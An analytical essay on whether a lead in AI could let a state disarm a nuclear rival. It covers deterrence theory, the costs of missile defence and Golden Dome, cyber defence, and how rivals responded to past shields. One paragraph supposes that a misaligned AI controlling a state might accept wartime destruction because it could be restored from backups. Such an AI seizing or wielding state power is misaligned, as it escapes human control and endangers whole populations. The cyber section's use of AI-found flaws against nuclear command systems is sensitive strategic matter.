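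- **Smaller nuclear powers:** they have fewer warheads for a shield to stop, fewer ways to deliver them and, for the most part, more dependence on others. China, for example, has leverage over North Korea through coal and food. The essay considers these states much easier to disarm or to reduce to vassals.

The conclusion about China supports the sceptics in the case that matters most to the current AI race. The conclusion about Russia is less convincing as an argument about deterrence, because economic decline does not remove warheads. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power and still struggle to coerce it on anything it cares about. Russia without AI might likewise become poor and isolated but remain too dangerous to invade.

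But the leader might never need to invade. It could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, and use propaganda and deniable sabotage to weaken the rival in between. In Fearon's auction, the rival has some protection because it can always raise the risk when a vital interest is at stake. The essay concedes that nobody can easily predict which demand will go too far. A leader that misjudged this could end up in a nuclear war without having planned a first strike.

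The length of the lead also matters. In the five-route example, ten years is more than enough if the leader's advantage disappears after three or four, so even a state with no AI would keep its deterrent throughout. The reply works best against states that may never catch up, which are also the rivals with the strongest motive to strike preventively.

A reader commenting on the essay challenges the premise about damage, arguing that AI systems could be restored from backups after a war, so an AI in control of a state might tolerate destruction that no human government would. The essay's author agrees that anyone who cares less about present losses needs a smaller lead before attacking, and thinks this could apply to authoritarian governments as well as to a misaligned AI. The sceptics' case depends on leaders valuing their cities, so it is much weaker for an attacker that does not.

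### When states wrongly believe they are exposed

Winter-Levy and Lalwani still see a danger in overestimating a rival's AI. A state that does so might build more warheads, put more of them on mobile launchers, give the crews authority to fire, and cut the number of steps between a warning and a counterattack. All of these make an accidental launch or an escalation more likely, especially in countries with less money and experience to manage nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

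Pimpale disagrees with them about what AI will be able to do, but expects states to behave in much the same way. He thinks states could enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning well before anyone finishes building the systems they fear. Horowitz similarly expects states that are less confident in their second strike to be more willing to use AI in their nuclear forces in dangerous ways.

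The difficulty of testing a disarming strike reassures the sceptics, but it also makes these fears harder to dispel. A leader that sees a 60 per cent chance of success should not attack, but a rival that sees even a 10 per cent chance of being disarmed has good reason to take precautions, and the leader can't easily prove that the chance is zero. Winter-Levy adds that better software for reading existing intelligence could be almost invisible from outside, whereas a missile shield or a vast network of ocean sensors would be visible for years. A rival might therefore miss a real breakthrough or fear one that never happened.

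Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis. Decoys, nets and quieter submarines would ease that fear by letting a government wait, whereas launch on warning and wider authority to fire would make it worse.

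## How good a defence AI could build, and how fast

Pimpale and the sceptics also disagree about whether a leading state could afford a defence good enough to stop whatever retaliation its rival could still launch after a first strike. Much of that disagreement is about prices, quantities and timelines, so arithmetic can settle part of it.

### What today's interceptors can do

The United States has one system meant to protect its whole territory from long-range missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Its interceptors are kept in silos in Alaska and California, and each carries a "kill vehicle", a small homing craft that destroys a warhead in space by colliding with it. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) still lists 44 interceptors. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) counts 20 interception tests since 1999, of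 which 11 succeeded.

To make up for misses, the crews would fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each shot fails 45 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, four shots will all fail about 4 per cent of the time (0.45⁴). At four shots each, the stock covers 11 warheads, but the chance of stopping all 11 is only about 63 per cent, because each has a 4 per cent chance of getting through. Five shots each would raise the chance of stopping any one warhead from 96 to 98 per cent, but the stock would then cover only eight.

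Assuming that interceptors fail independently favours the defence. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a shared design flaw makes every interceptor miss, and that otherwise each shot works 69 per cent of the time. A single shot still succeeds 55 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of four shots succeeds is only 79 per cent, and more shots cannot raise it above 80 per cent.

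The tests were also easier than a war would be. According to the American Physical Society, only two used targets that imitated the warheads of intercontinental missiles, and none involved several missiles at once. Twenty results are also a small sample, consistent with a true success rate from about a third to about three quarters, which would put the four-shot figure between 80 and more than 99 per cent.

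Even small attacks could exhaust the stock. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) gives sizes for several attacks far short of all-out war. The last column of the table applies the four-shot rule to them.

| Attack | Missiles | Warheads | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch of one missile | 1 | 5–10 | 20–40 |
| Limited coercive strike by Russia or China | 12 | 60 | 240 |
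| Unauthorised launch by one Russian submarine | 16 | About 100 | About 400 |

The shield in the earlier worked example, which could stop 180 warheads, would need 720 interceptors, about sixteen times the present stock.

### Decoys

All these calculations assume that the defence knows which objects are warheads. In space there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon follows the same path as the warhead released beside it. If the radars and infrared sensors cannot tell them apart, the defence has to shoot at everything. At four interceptors per target, one warhead and ten convincing decoys would use up all 44 interceptors.

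Better pattern recognition should help distinguish warheads from decoys, but software can work only with the data the sensors collect. The American Physical Society notes that the objects appear to the kill vehicle's sensors as points of light until a few seconds before impact. In past tests with decoys, the Pentagon chose decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance with the difference to look for. An enemy would not use such distinct decoys or reveal the difference in advance. Pimpale suggests using lasers to tell them apart, because a pulse of light would nudge a balloon off course but barely move a heavy warhead. That may well be the right approach, but someone would have to build the lasers and test them against realistic targets, and AI would speed up the design more than the building and testing.

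### Why a defence in orbit needs so many interceptors

Hitting a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are burning, largely avoids the decoy problem because the missile has not yet released its decoys or warheads. But this phase lasts only three to five minutes on current missiles. Interceptors on land are usually too far away to arrive in time, so designers put them in orbit, where nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment.

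Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, adapt a method from 1990 to work out how many a defender would need. In simplified form:

*interceptors needed = missiles launched together × (area the interceptors fly over ÷ area one interceptor can reach)*

Suppose North Korea launches four missiles that burn out in 100 seconds, sooner than its present ones do. If detecting the launch and deciding to respond takes 30 seconds, an interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres a second has 70 seconds left and can reach targets up to 280 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers about one 1,400th of the area the interceptors pass over. The defender therefore needs about 1,400 interceptors in orbit for each missile, or roughly 5,600 for all four, with no spares for misses.

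Reach depends on time, and the area covered depends on the square of reach, so a few seconds matter a great deal. Cutting the decision time to 15 seconds reduces the number needed from about 5,600 to 3,800, and lengthening it to 45 seconds raises it to 9,100. AI could plausibly decide in 15 seconds. But no person would then have time to approve the shot, and Lair and colleagues warn that the system might fire on a peaceful space launch.

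Estimates of how many interceptors are needed differ mainly because analysts assume different missiles and decision times. Todd Harrison, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief, puts the number at about 950 per missile. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) cites 1,600 for four slow-burning North Korean missiles and about 40,000 for ten fast-burning ones. Lair and colleagues calculate that China's densest silo field, with 110 missiles, would require about 27,000 interceptors costing $118 billion, assuming the 30-second decision time and the 4-kilometre-a-second interceptor. A field of 34 of Russia's slower-burning Sarmat missiles would require about 2,600 interceptors costing $11 billion, but this figure counts interceptions that might come after some warheads had separated.

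These costs recur because satellites in such low orbits last only about five years. Lair and colleagues expect the owner to replace a fifth of them each year, which would cost $24 billion a year for the Chinese field. Defense One (2026) points out that interceptors in higher orbits, designed to hit warheads later in flight, would need replacing only every ten years or so but would face the decoys again.

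### Golden Dome as it stands

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prices programmes for the US Congress, estimated in May 2026 that a system that does everything President Trump ordered, with layers of defence on land, at sea and in space, would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Guetlein, who runs the programme, had said in March that the programme would cost $185 billion over ten years. According to the Arms Control Association, he maintains that outside estimators misunderstand the design, which the Pentagon has kept largely secret. A CBO official says the Pentagon has refused the office's requests for briefings.

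The two figures may be closer than they look. Interceptors in orbit make up about 70 per cent of the CBO's total, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Without them, $360 billion remains, or $18 billion a year, which is almost exactly Guetlein's annual rate. So the general's number is believable for a programme with few interceptors in orbit, and hard to believe for one with tens of thousands. (Neither programme would really spend the same amount every year, so the match is suggestive at best.)

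The programme has not committed to a large constellation. In August 2026 twelve contractors passed ground tests, including tests of propulsion and of sending data from sensors to interceptors. Every team that succeeds in the flight tests that come next will receive $126 million, and the first to steer its interceptors to a chosen point in space will receive a further $40 million. Production contracts will follow only if Guetlein's office judges the system feasible. A statement of the programme's strategy in The Cipher Brief's *The Costly Illusion of the Golden Dome* concedes that fighting cheap missiles with a small supply of multi-million-dollar interceptors is "economically untenable".

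The work could stop for lack of money before it reaches any physical limit. Congress provided $5.6 billion for interceptors in orbit in July 2025. The administration wants another $18 billion for Golden Dome in 2027, but the Republican leader in the Senate indicated in September that the money was unlikely to come. General Guetlein had already warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). A former Defense Department official has also warned that the project may not outlast Trump's presidency (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

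Lamb and Grego see "no prospect" of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future. Such a defence would have to destroy hundreds or thousands of missiles or their warheads, despite decoys and new weapons that Russia and China designed to get past it. Guetlein comes close to conceding this, since the first stage of his plan is meant to stop small attacks. Lamb and Grego doubt that it will stop even those, because they expect that for the next 15 years the existing interceptors will remain unreliable against more than a few missiles with simple decoys. They also led the American Physical Society's study, so their essays and that study count as one body of expert opinion rather than three. The Atlantic Council has published the opposing view that a layered defence with interceptors in orbit is achievable today, though no flight test yet supports it.

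Pimpale's argument is about a leader that has already destroyed most of a rival's missiles. Such a leader would need a much less capable defence than Lamb and Grego's main standard requires. They include this case, as "a ragged retaliation", among the smaller attacks that some experts want the system to handle.

### The argument that AI could reverse the cost

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale accepts that a shield against an intact arsenal is implausible, but argues that AI could make a shield against a few dozen surviving warheads cheap enough to build. In an example from his shorter essay, AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million.

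That example requires a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall for military hardware in general. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, before counting misses and decoys.

His evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Pimpale divides their spending into three parts:

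- research and development, 28 to 48 per cent;
- administration, sales and other overheads, 21 to 22 per cent;
- the cost of making and launching the product, 31 to 51 per cent.

AI could do most of the work in the first two categories. But even if both became free, total costs would fall only to between 31 and 51 per cent of their current level, a two- to threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would also require the cost of making and launching to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent.

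Pimpale reasonably replies that manufacturing costs include a good deal of office work, such as quality control and test engineering, and that bought-in components are expensive for the same reasons as the finished rocket. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Defence suppliers also have extra paperwork and pay more for staff with security clearances. A tenfold cut in the cost of military equipment is therefore conceivable if every firm along the supply chain adopts AI.

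#### Interceptors on the ground

Each existing interceptor costs about $70 million. Pimpale thinks a company like SpaceX could make one for perhaps a quarter of that without AI, and that AI could bring the price down to about $3 million. More than half of the savings would therefore come from better management, which a rival can copy without catching up in AI.

Each interceptor's silo costs another $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, and Pimpale does not expect AI to change that cost much. At today's prices, the 720 interceptors in the 180-warhead shield would cost about $65 billion with their silos. If each interceptor cost $3 million, the total would be about $17 billion, of which $15 billion would be for silos. A 96 per cent cut in the price of an interceptor would therefore cut the price of the shield by 74 per cent. Pimpale suggests that keeping several interceptors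 in each battery would save more.

Missile interceptors are still expensive. The American Physical Society puts the cost of the next American interceptor, due from 2028, at $18 billion for 31 missiles, or more than half a billion dollars each. But much of that is development cost spread over a tiny production run, and Pimpale expects AI to reduce this kind of cost.

Putting several kill vehicles on each missile would help more than cheap rockets alone. If the $3 million covers ten of them, which is a generous assumption, four shots at a warhead cost $1.2 million. An extra warhead costs the attacker $10 million in the earlier example of Nitze's test, so the defender would spend 12 cents to cancel each dollar of offence. But if each warhead came with ten convincing decoys, the defender would have to shoot at all eleven objects, which would cost $13.2 million and put the attacker ahead again.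 So even at Pimpale's prices, the result depends on whether the defender can tell warheads from decoys.

#### Interceptors in orbit

Pimpale's larger proposal is a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors, each weighing about a tonne, for around $20 billion. He assumes that launch costs $100 a kilogram and that each interceptor costs $100,000 to build, so launch and construction would each total about $10 billion.

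He cautiously assumes that 10,000 interceptors are needed for every missile in a salvo from one place, about ten times Harrison's figure, but his prices are much less cautious. Lair and colleagues use a commercial launch price of about $4,200 a kilogram and a cost of $1.3 million for each interceptor, which they regard as an unlikely best case. The kill vehicle alone on one existing American interceptor costs about $60 million in today's money. The table shows the cost of 100,000 interceptors under each combination of prices, assuming that a fifth need replacing every year.

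| Launch price per kg | Cost to build each interceptor | Cost of 100,000 | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100,000 | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| $100 | $1.3 million | $140 billion | $28 billion |
| $4,200 | $100,000 | $430 billion | $86 billion |
| $4,200 | $1.3 million | $550 billion | $110 billion |

Most of the saving comes from cheaper launches. Pimpale's launch price depends on a large reusable rocket such as SpaceX's Starship flying often and cheaply, which might happen without any breakthrough in AI. A government might also pay less than a commercial customer, since one report put SpaceX's own cost at about $857 a kilogram. At that price, with $100,000 interceptors, the constellation would cost about $96 billion, which a country that spends over $800 billion a year on defence could still afford.

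The cost-exchange ratio favours a rival that can afford to keep more missiles together, even if AI makes every interceptor cheap. On Pimpale's figures, each further missile that the rival can launch from the same place at the same time requires 10,000 more interceptors, which would cost $2 billion at $200,000 each to build and launch. With Harrison's figure of 950 interceptors per missile, the cost is $190 million. A submarine with 16 missiles would require 160,000 interceptors by Pimpale's rule, rather than 100,000.

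Pimpale judges the shield only against the missiles that survive a first strike. This is reasonable, but whether the defence is affordable then depends on how well the first strike works.

### Factories, rockets and tests

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years before it could attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation, and that building the missile defence would take three to five years. He also says that launch rates and production lines would determine the schedule, and that making hundreds of thousands of interceptors depends on practical factory knowledge that AI may not have.

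Launching the 100,000-tonne constellation would take some 5,700 flights of a Falcon 9, the rocket on which the $4,200 price is based, which carries about 17.5 tonnes to low orbit. Spread over four years, that is nearly four launches a day, and replacing satellites would later take more than three a day for as long as the shield operated. A rocket that carried 100 tonnes could launch the initial constellation in 1,000 flights. SpaceX's Starlink network, with more than 10,000 satellites, shows that a company can mass-produce spacecraft and launch them by the thousand, although Starlink satellites do not have to intercept missiles.

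Testing could take the longest. A government that wanted to be 95 per cent confident that its interceptor works at least nine times in ten would need 29 successful tests in a row. At the past quarter-century's rate of less than one test a year, that would take about 36 years. With cheap interceptors and targets, it could test every month and finish in under two and a half years if every test succeeded. After a failure, it would have to find the fault, change the design and start the count again. AI can shorten the search for the fault, and simulations can reveal many mistakes before a flight, but neither can show how the system would perform against enemy decoys it has not been tested against.

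A government in a hurry could skip much of this, as the United States has done before. President George W. Bush wanted the present system in place by 2004, two years after he withdrew the country from the ABM Treaty, and the Pentagon exempted it from the usual rule of testing before buying. Most interceptors went into their silos before their design had passed an interception test. The American Physical Society reports that the responsible agency then made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle, and abandoned the last in 2019 after its cost had tripled.

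A fast programme of this kind could deliver interceptors without anyone reliably knowing how well they work. That uncertainty should discourage a careful leader from striking first more than it reassures the rival.

### Is an AI lead long enough?

Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by about seven months, but thinks the lead could easily reverse because China's greater industrial capacity helps it more the longer the competition lasts. In late 2026, the best Chinese models that anyone can download are still some months behind the leading American ones. Public models are an imperfect guide because the leading American laboratories have stronger models they have not released.

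Construction would take three to five years, so if the rival obtained equally good AI seven months after the leader began building, the leader would still have between two and a half and four and a half years of work left. The leader's own AI would have improved by then, and Pimpale expects it to keep producing answers to the rival's countermeasures faster than the rival can adapt. But the rival may not need the best AI to make decoys or add warheads.

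If the rival instead decided to build the same shield, and both took four years, the leader would have a working shield to itself for only seven months. A rival with better factories might finish first. The rival would see the leader's constellation going up for most of those four years. A short AI lead could therefore give the rival a long warning period in which it has a reason to strike, followed by a brief period in which the leader has the advantage and a reason to strike.

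The leader's advantage would last longer only if its AI lead grew during construction, and there is some evidence that it could. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation group METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

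How this changes the gap depends on whether the rival speeds up too. If both countries double their pace, the rival needs only three and a half months to make what was seven months' worth of progress. If only the leader doubles its pace, in four years it makes progress that would previously have taken eight. The gap then grows from seven months to about four years and seven months, which is long enough to matter for a weapons programme. METR's estimate covers one American company, so it cannot show whether the rival is speeding up too.

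Copying also affects a country's lead in AI. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that an American official saw training on the outputs of American models as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. If the official is right, a government that kept its best models secret for military work might lengthen its lead considerably.

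Faster software research would not by itself speed up factories. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and fixing a production line that keeps turning out faulty seals is a less clearly defined problem. AI would most likely shorten the schedule by improving an existing programme. A country that already had launch sites, tracking satellites and a tested interceptor could turn a lead in AI into a better defence much sooner than one starting from nothing. Golden Dome might matter most as a programme that AI could later improve, even if its first version works badly.

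### Cyber defence

A state can repair software in days or weeks without launching rockets or building factories, so a seven-month lead is long enough to be useful in cyber defence.

AI already finds flaws faster than people fix them. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article by Clubic, reports more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI, though attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of them. Anthropic's Glasswing project uses AI to find flaws and lists them in a public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent had a recorded fix.

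Repair can be fast despite the backlog. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft controls its own code and pays engineers to maintain it, while much widely used software depends on volunteers. A government that owned the code in its command networks would be more like Microsoft. But armed forces run old equipment that they cannot easily switch off, and a faulty repair to a missile-warning system could be worse than the flaw. People may therefore spend months checking that a repair is safe, even if AI can write it in minutes.

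A lead in cyber defence alone lacks the main danger of a missile shield, the temptation to strike first. In the worked example, perfectly secure networks would stop no warheads, so the leader's threshold for striking would stay at 20 per cent. Secure networks should also make waiting safer for the leader and give the rival less to gain from attacking first, as protection for silos and command posts does.

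The danger comes from using the same AI to find flaws in the rival's software. If the leader could use those flaws to stop half of the rival's 200 surviving warheads from launching, a shield that stopped 90 of the other 100 would let through only 10. The leader's threshold would then be about 1 per cent, lower than with a shield twice the size and no cyberattack. Because nobody could rehearse such an attack, the possibility of one gives the rival more reason to worry than it gives the leader to strike.

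Flaws in the rival's systems also lose their value when the rival repairs them. A leader that had collected many of these flaws might feel pressure to use them before the rival's AI caught up, so the preventive motive also applies in cyberspace. The leader's repairs to its own software would mostly keep their value after its lead ended.

Outsiders can count satellites but not software repairs, so a cyber lead gives the rival no obvious construction project to attack and less time to organise a preventive war. The drawback of this secrecy is that the rival might notice only that its spies were losing access to the leader's networks, one after another. It could interpret this as ordinary maintenance or as preparation for an attack, and it would have lost some of its best ways to tell the difference.

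## How rivals responded to missile defences

A government that sees a rival building a missile defence can attack, build more weapons or wait. The models of fear and preventive war explain why it might attack, but not how often governments do. Nuclear powers have faced an opponent's missile defence, built or merely announced, in four main episodes since the early 1960s, and none attacked. They mostly designed or built new weapons, though in each case they also had other reasons to do so.

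### Moscow's defences and the move to multiple warheads

The Soviet Union began building the first working missile defence, around Moscow, in 1962–63. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002), the Soviet Union planned 128 interceptors but had completed only 64 by 1970. The system could handle an attack of six to eight missiles, a size that had seemed plausible in 1959. By the late 1960s the United States had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land alone.

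American officials knew that the system was weak. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff wrote that a "very small number of missiles" carrying decoys and radar-confusing chaff could probably overwhelm it. Officials worried more about what might follow. The Soviets were building a second system across their north-western approaches, and US intelligence agencies disagreed about whether it could stop missiles or only bombers. In December 1966 McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* advised planning for Soviet defences around all the major cities by the early 1970s. Its worst case was 7,200 interceptors by 1974, more than a hundred times the number the Soviets had completed by 1970.

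The United States prepared for something close to that worst case. It spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on decoys and similar aids. It also developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that a single missile could send to different targets. In another draft memorandum, McNamara recommended them for 400 Minuteman missiles and for 31 submarines carrying the new Poseidon missile (unrelated to the Russian torpedo of the same name). The first MIRVs entered service in 1970, seven or eight years after work began on the defences around Moscow. According to *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* (1969), by May 1969 the United States had built or programmed enough to overwhelm a far larger defence than its intelligence agencies expected.

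The US Air Force also planned to destroy the defences at the start of any nuclear war. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) reports that in early 1968 the Air Force aimed more than 100 Minutemen, over a tenth of its intercontinental missiles, at Soviet missile-defence sites. By 1991 the war plan assigned 69 warheads to a single radar near Moscow, even though officials considered the shield nearly useless.

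McNamara expected the Soviets to react to an American shield in much the same way. He estimated that Soviet retaliation after an American first strike in 1976 would kill 80 million Americans. A heavy shield and related programmes, costing at least $20 billion, would reduce deaths to 5 million if the Soviets did nothing. If they added 650 mobile missiles, the toll would rise to 70 million.

The cost of this response depended on how much damage the Soviets thought they needed to threaten. To offset each dollar of American spending, they would have to spend 25 cents if they thought threatening 22 million American deaths was enough, but about $1.67 if they thought they needed to threaten 66 million. A rival that thinks it can deter an attack by threatening less damage can therefore offset a missile defence for much less money.

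McNamara said the Soviets were virtually certain to respond to an American missile defence, but they were already expanding their forces before one was built. They were deploying missiles faster than American analysts had forecast, and McNamara thought they could have 800 to 1,100 intercontinental missiles by mid-1971. They had a good reason to build, since in the early 1960s the United States had about ten times as many long-range delivery vehicles as they did.

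The ABM Treaty of 1972 then limited both sides' defences. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress that this "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. But the United States kept adding MIRVs, and the Soviets deployed their first in 1975. That same year, the United States deployed and promptly shut down its Safeguard missile defence system. In *MIRV* (1976), a classified history, Daniel Buchonnet of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory asked why the Soviets had deployed MIRVs when neither the United States nor China had extensive defences to overcome.

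The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig argues in *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021) that if only a handful of 200 heavy missiles will survive a first strike, a government would rather each carried ten warheads than one. He found that missile defence played no part in the outcome of the "small civil war", a Soviet dispute over the next generation of missiles.

The American motive for MIRVs is harder to establish, partly because officials gave different accounts. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes testimony from 1968–69 by John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, who traced the idea to 1961–62, when planners had more targets than Minuteman missiles. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told senators that the programme had nothing to do with the Moscow interceptors, because its funding began before anyone knew of them. But in a 1985 essay, which Michael Krepon quotes in *Retrospectives on MIRVing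 in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), Laird called MIRVs "a needed hedge" against Soviet defences.

The physicist Richard Garwin's explanation reconciles most of this: McNamara wanted MIRVs because the Soviets might one day build a serious defence, while the armed forces wanted them because more warheads can destroy more targets. McNamara could also use them to resist the generals' demands for more missiles. Krepon gives most weight to the Soviet build-up, which was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and to the American wish to be able to strike Soviet forces. Buchonnet's history also lists a better first strike among the expected benefits, according to the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*.

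Moscow's defences probably helped to justify MIRVs, but they did not inspire the idea. They also do not explain why the United States kept MIRVs after the ABM Treaty. By then the armed forces had other uses for them, and the Nixon administration never seriously considered giving them up.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan's missile shield never got beyond research, so the Soviets were responding to a plan. Their leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to weaken Soviet retaliation after an American first strike. US intelligence analysts thought the Soviets saw their own defences the same way. In one estimate, the analysts judged that Moscow would have little confidence in stopping a full American attack, but would value its defences against retaliation "degraded" by a Soviet first strike.

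The best evidence of what Soviet officials believed in private comes from Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party leadership. Officials were slower to act than their public protests suggested. In the third quarter of 1983, just after Reagan's speech, the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry held about 20 meetings, and Podvig could not link the subject of any of them to the shield. A group of experts under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov later concluded that even prototype laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

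The Soviet Union first tried to copy the American programme. In July 1985 it approved two large research efforts, covering ground-based defences and space weapons, so that it would have the technology by 1995 if it needed its own shield. Most of the projects were older than Reagan's speech, and the arms industry used the American programme to win support for them. One was Skif, a laser satellite project dating from 1976. The Soviets launched a mock-up in May 1987, after cancelling most of its experiments to avoid harming arms talks, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Work on Skif had stopped by September.

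The Soviet leadership turned to cheaper ways of defeating a missile shield. In October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures, and it had a detailed programme by July 1987. Engineers proposed engines that burned out sooner, missiles that spun so that a laser could not keep heating one spot, and new decoys. They also studied a heavy missile with eight second stages, which would split into eight targets while still climbing. A parallel programme covered direct attacks on the shield's satellites.

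The Soviets never deployed the missile countermeasures, which were planned in case the talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Most would have had to wait for the next generation of missiles in the mid-1990s. An upgraded anti-satellite weapon did enter service in April 1991, eight years after Reagan's speech, but it was out of service by August 1993.

Podvig argues that these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to the shield and to accept arms reductions. When the Soviets agreed in November 1984 to resume talks, their internal estimates had not yet taken the programme specifically into account, although the shield's supporters had expected fear of it to make them negotiate. At Reykjavik the Soviets offered large cuts, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit the shield. Podvig also finds no sign that the response put measurable strain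 on the Soviet economy, since the expensive projects already existed and most of the others stayed on paper.

Podvig describes a choice in Moscow between copying the missile shield, countering it and negotiating it away. His account is one scholar's reading of one collection of documents, but documents written at the time are better evidence than the memoirs of Soviet officials, which contradict one another.

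### After the United States left the ABM Treaty

The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 and began installing interceptors, of which it now has 44. It later put other defences in Europe and South Korea, and said they were meant only to counter Iran and North Korea. Russia and China did not believe this. In 2016 President Putin called the withdrawal a major blow to the strategic balance and said it left Russia no choice but to improve its offensive missiles. China objected that the radar of an American battery in South Korea threatened its security.

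In 2018 Putin announced new weapons, including the Sarmat missile, the Poseidon torpedo and Avangard, a vehicle that glides through the atmosphere to avoid interception. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) treats these weapons as a direct response to the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia put Avangard into service at the end of 2019, seventeen years after the United States withdrew from the treaty.

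The 44 American interceptors can engage only about 11 warheads, and Russia had well over a thousand. The system could not have threatened Russia's retaliation unless a first strike had already destroyed almost all of those warheads. Lamb and Grego argue that rivals respond to what a defence might become as well as to what it can do now. Dmitry Stefanovich similarly observes in *The Indispensable Link* that in past arms races a perceived imbalance often mattered much more than the real one. Both arguments are plausible, but a government that wants new missiles anyway can also make them.

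Avangard's history partly supports each side of this dispute. The weapon grew out of Albatros, a project that Soviet designers proposed in 1987 as a way to get past Reagan's planned missile shield. The Soviets flew the glide vehicle twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, this time presenting it as an answer to the new American deployment. Supporters of missile defence are right that the weapon did not originate in 2002, but its designers had promoted it from the start as a response to a shield that the United States planned and never built.

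Russia also had to replace ageing Soviet missiles. From 2011 to February 2026, the New START treaty capped its deployed warheads, so it could not legally add many more. The cap may be one reason Russia developed new kinds of weapon instead.

China had no such cap and has expanded to about 600 warheads. Its arsenal was smaller than Russia's, so it had more to fear from a limited missile defence. But most of its expansion came after about 2020, when the number of American interceptors had barely changed for years. Growing wealth, the dispute over Taiwan and fear of other American weapons probably contributed too. Nobody outside China can say how much each factor mattered, because there is no Chinese equivalent of Kataev's papers.

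North Korea faced a simpler problem, a missile-defence battery whose radar covers only one direction. Jeffrey Lewis, an analyst cited in Unredacted, suggested that North Korea could fire missiles from a submarine behind the radar, although decoys would be much cheaper.

### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered the design of Golden Dome in January 2025. Its orbital interceptors have yet to fly, but China and Russia objected within months, calling the programme deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. In August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said that Golden Dome included offensive strike capabilities (the state agency RIA Novosti, *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"*, 2026). Two months later Vorontsov, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, said that the United States would soon place strike weapons in space (RIA Novosti, *США планируют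 развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД*, 2026).

As well as objecting, China has tested a weapon in space. Three people familiar with the test told Reuters that in late October 2026 a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes this as the first publicly known test of its kind. It is not known whether the projectile hit. The Pentagon has confirmed that China tested a space weapon, without giving details. The tracking company LeoLabs saw slight oddities in the satellite's behaviour on 27 October, but told Axios that it could not clearly link them to a weapons test (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*).

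This test may not have been a response to Golden Dome, because China had probably started work on the weapon before Trump's order. The satellite went into orbit in March 2026, only 14 months after the order, and few countries could design and build a new kind of weapon that quickly. The test may also have had little to do with shooting down missiles on a useful scale. Victoria Samson, of the Secure World Foundation, points out that China would need "thousands and thousands of interceptors" to cover the Earth, just as the United States would.

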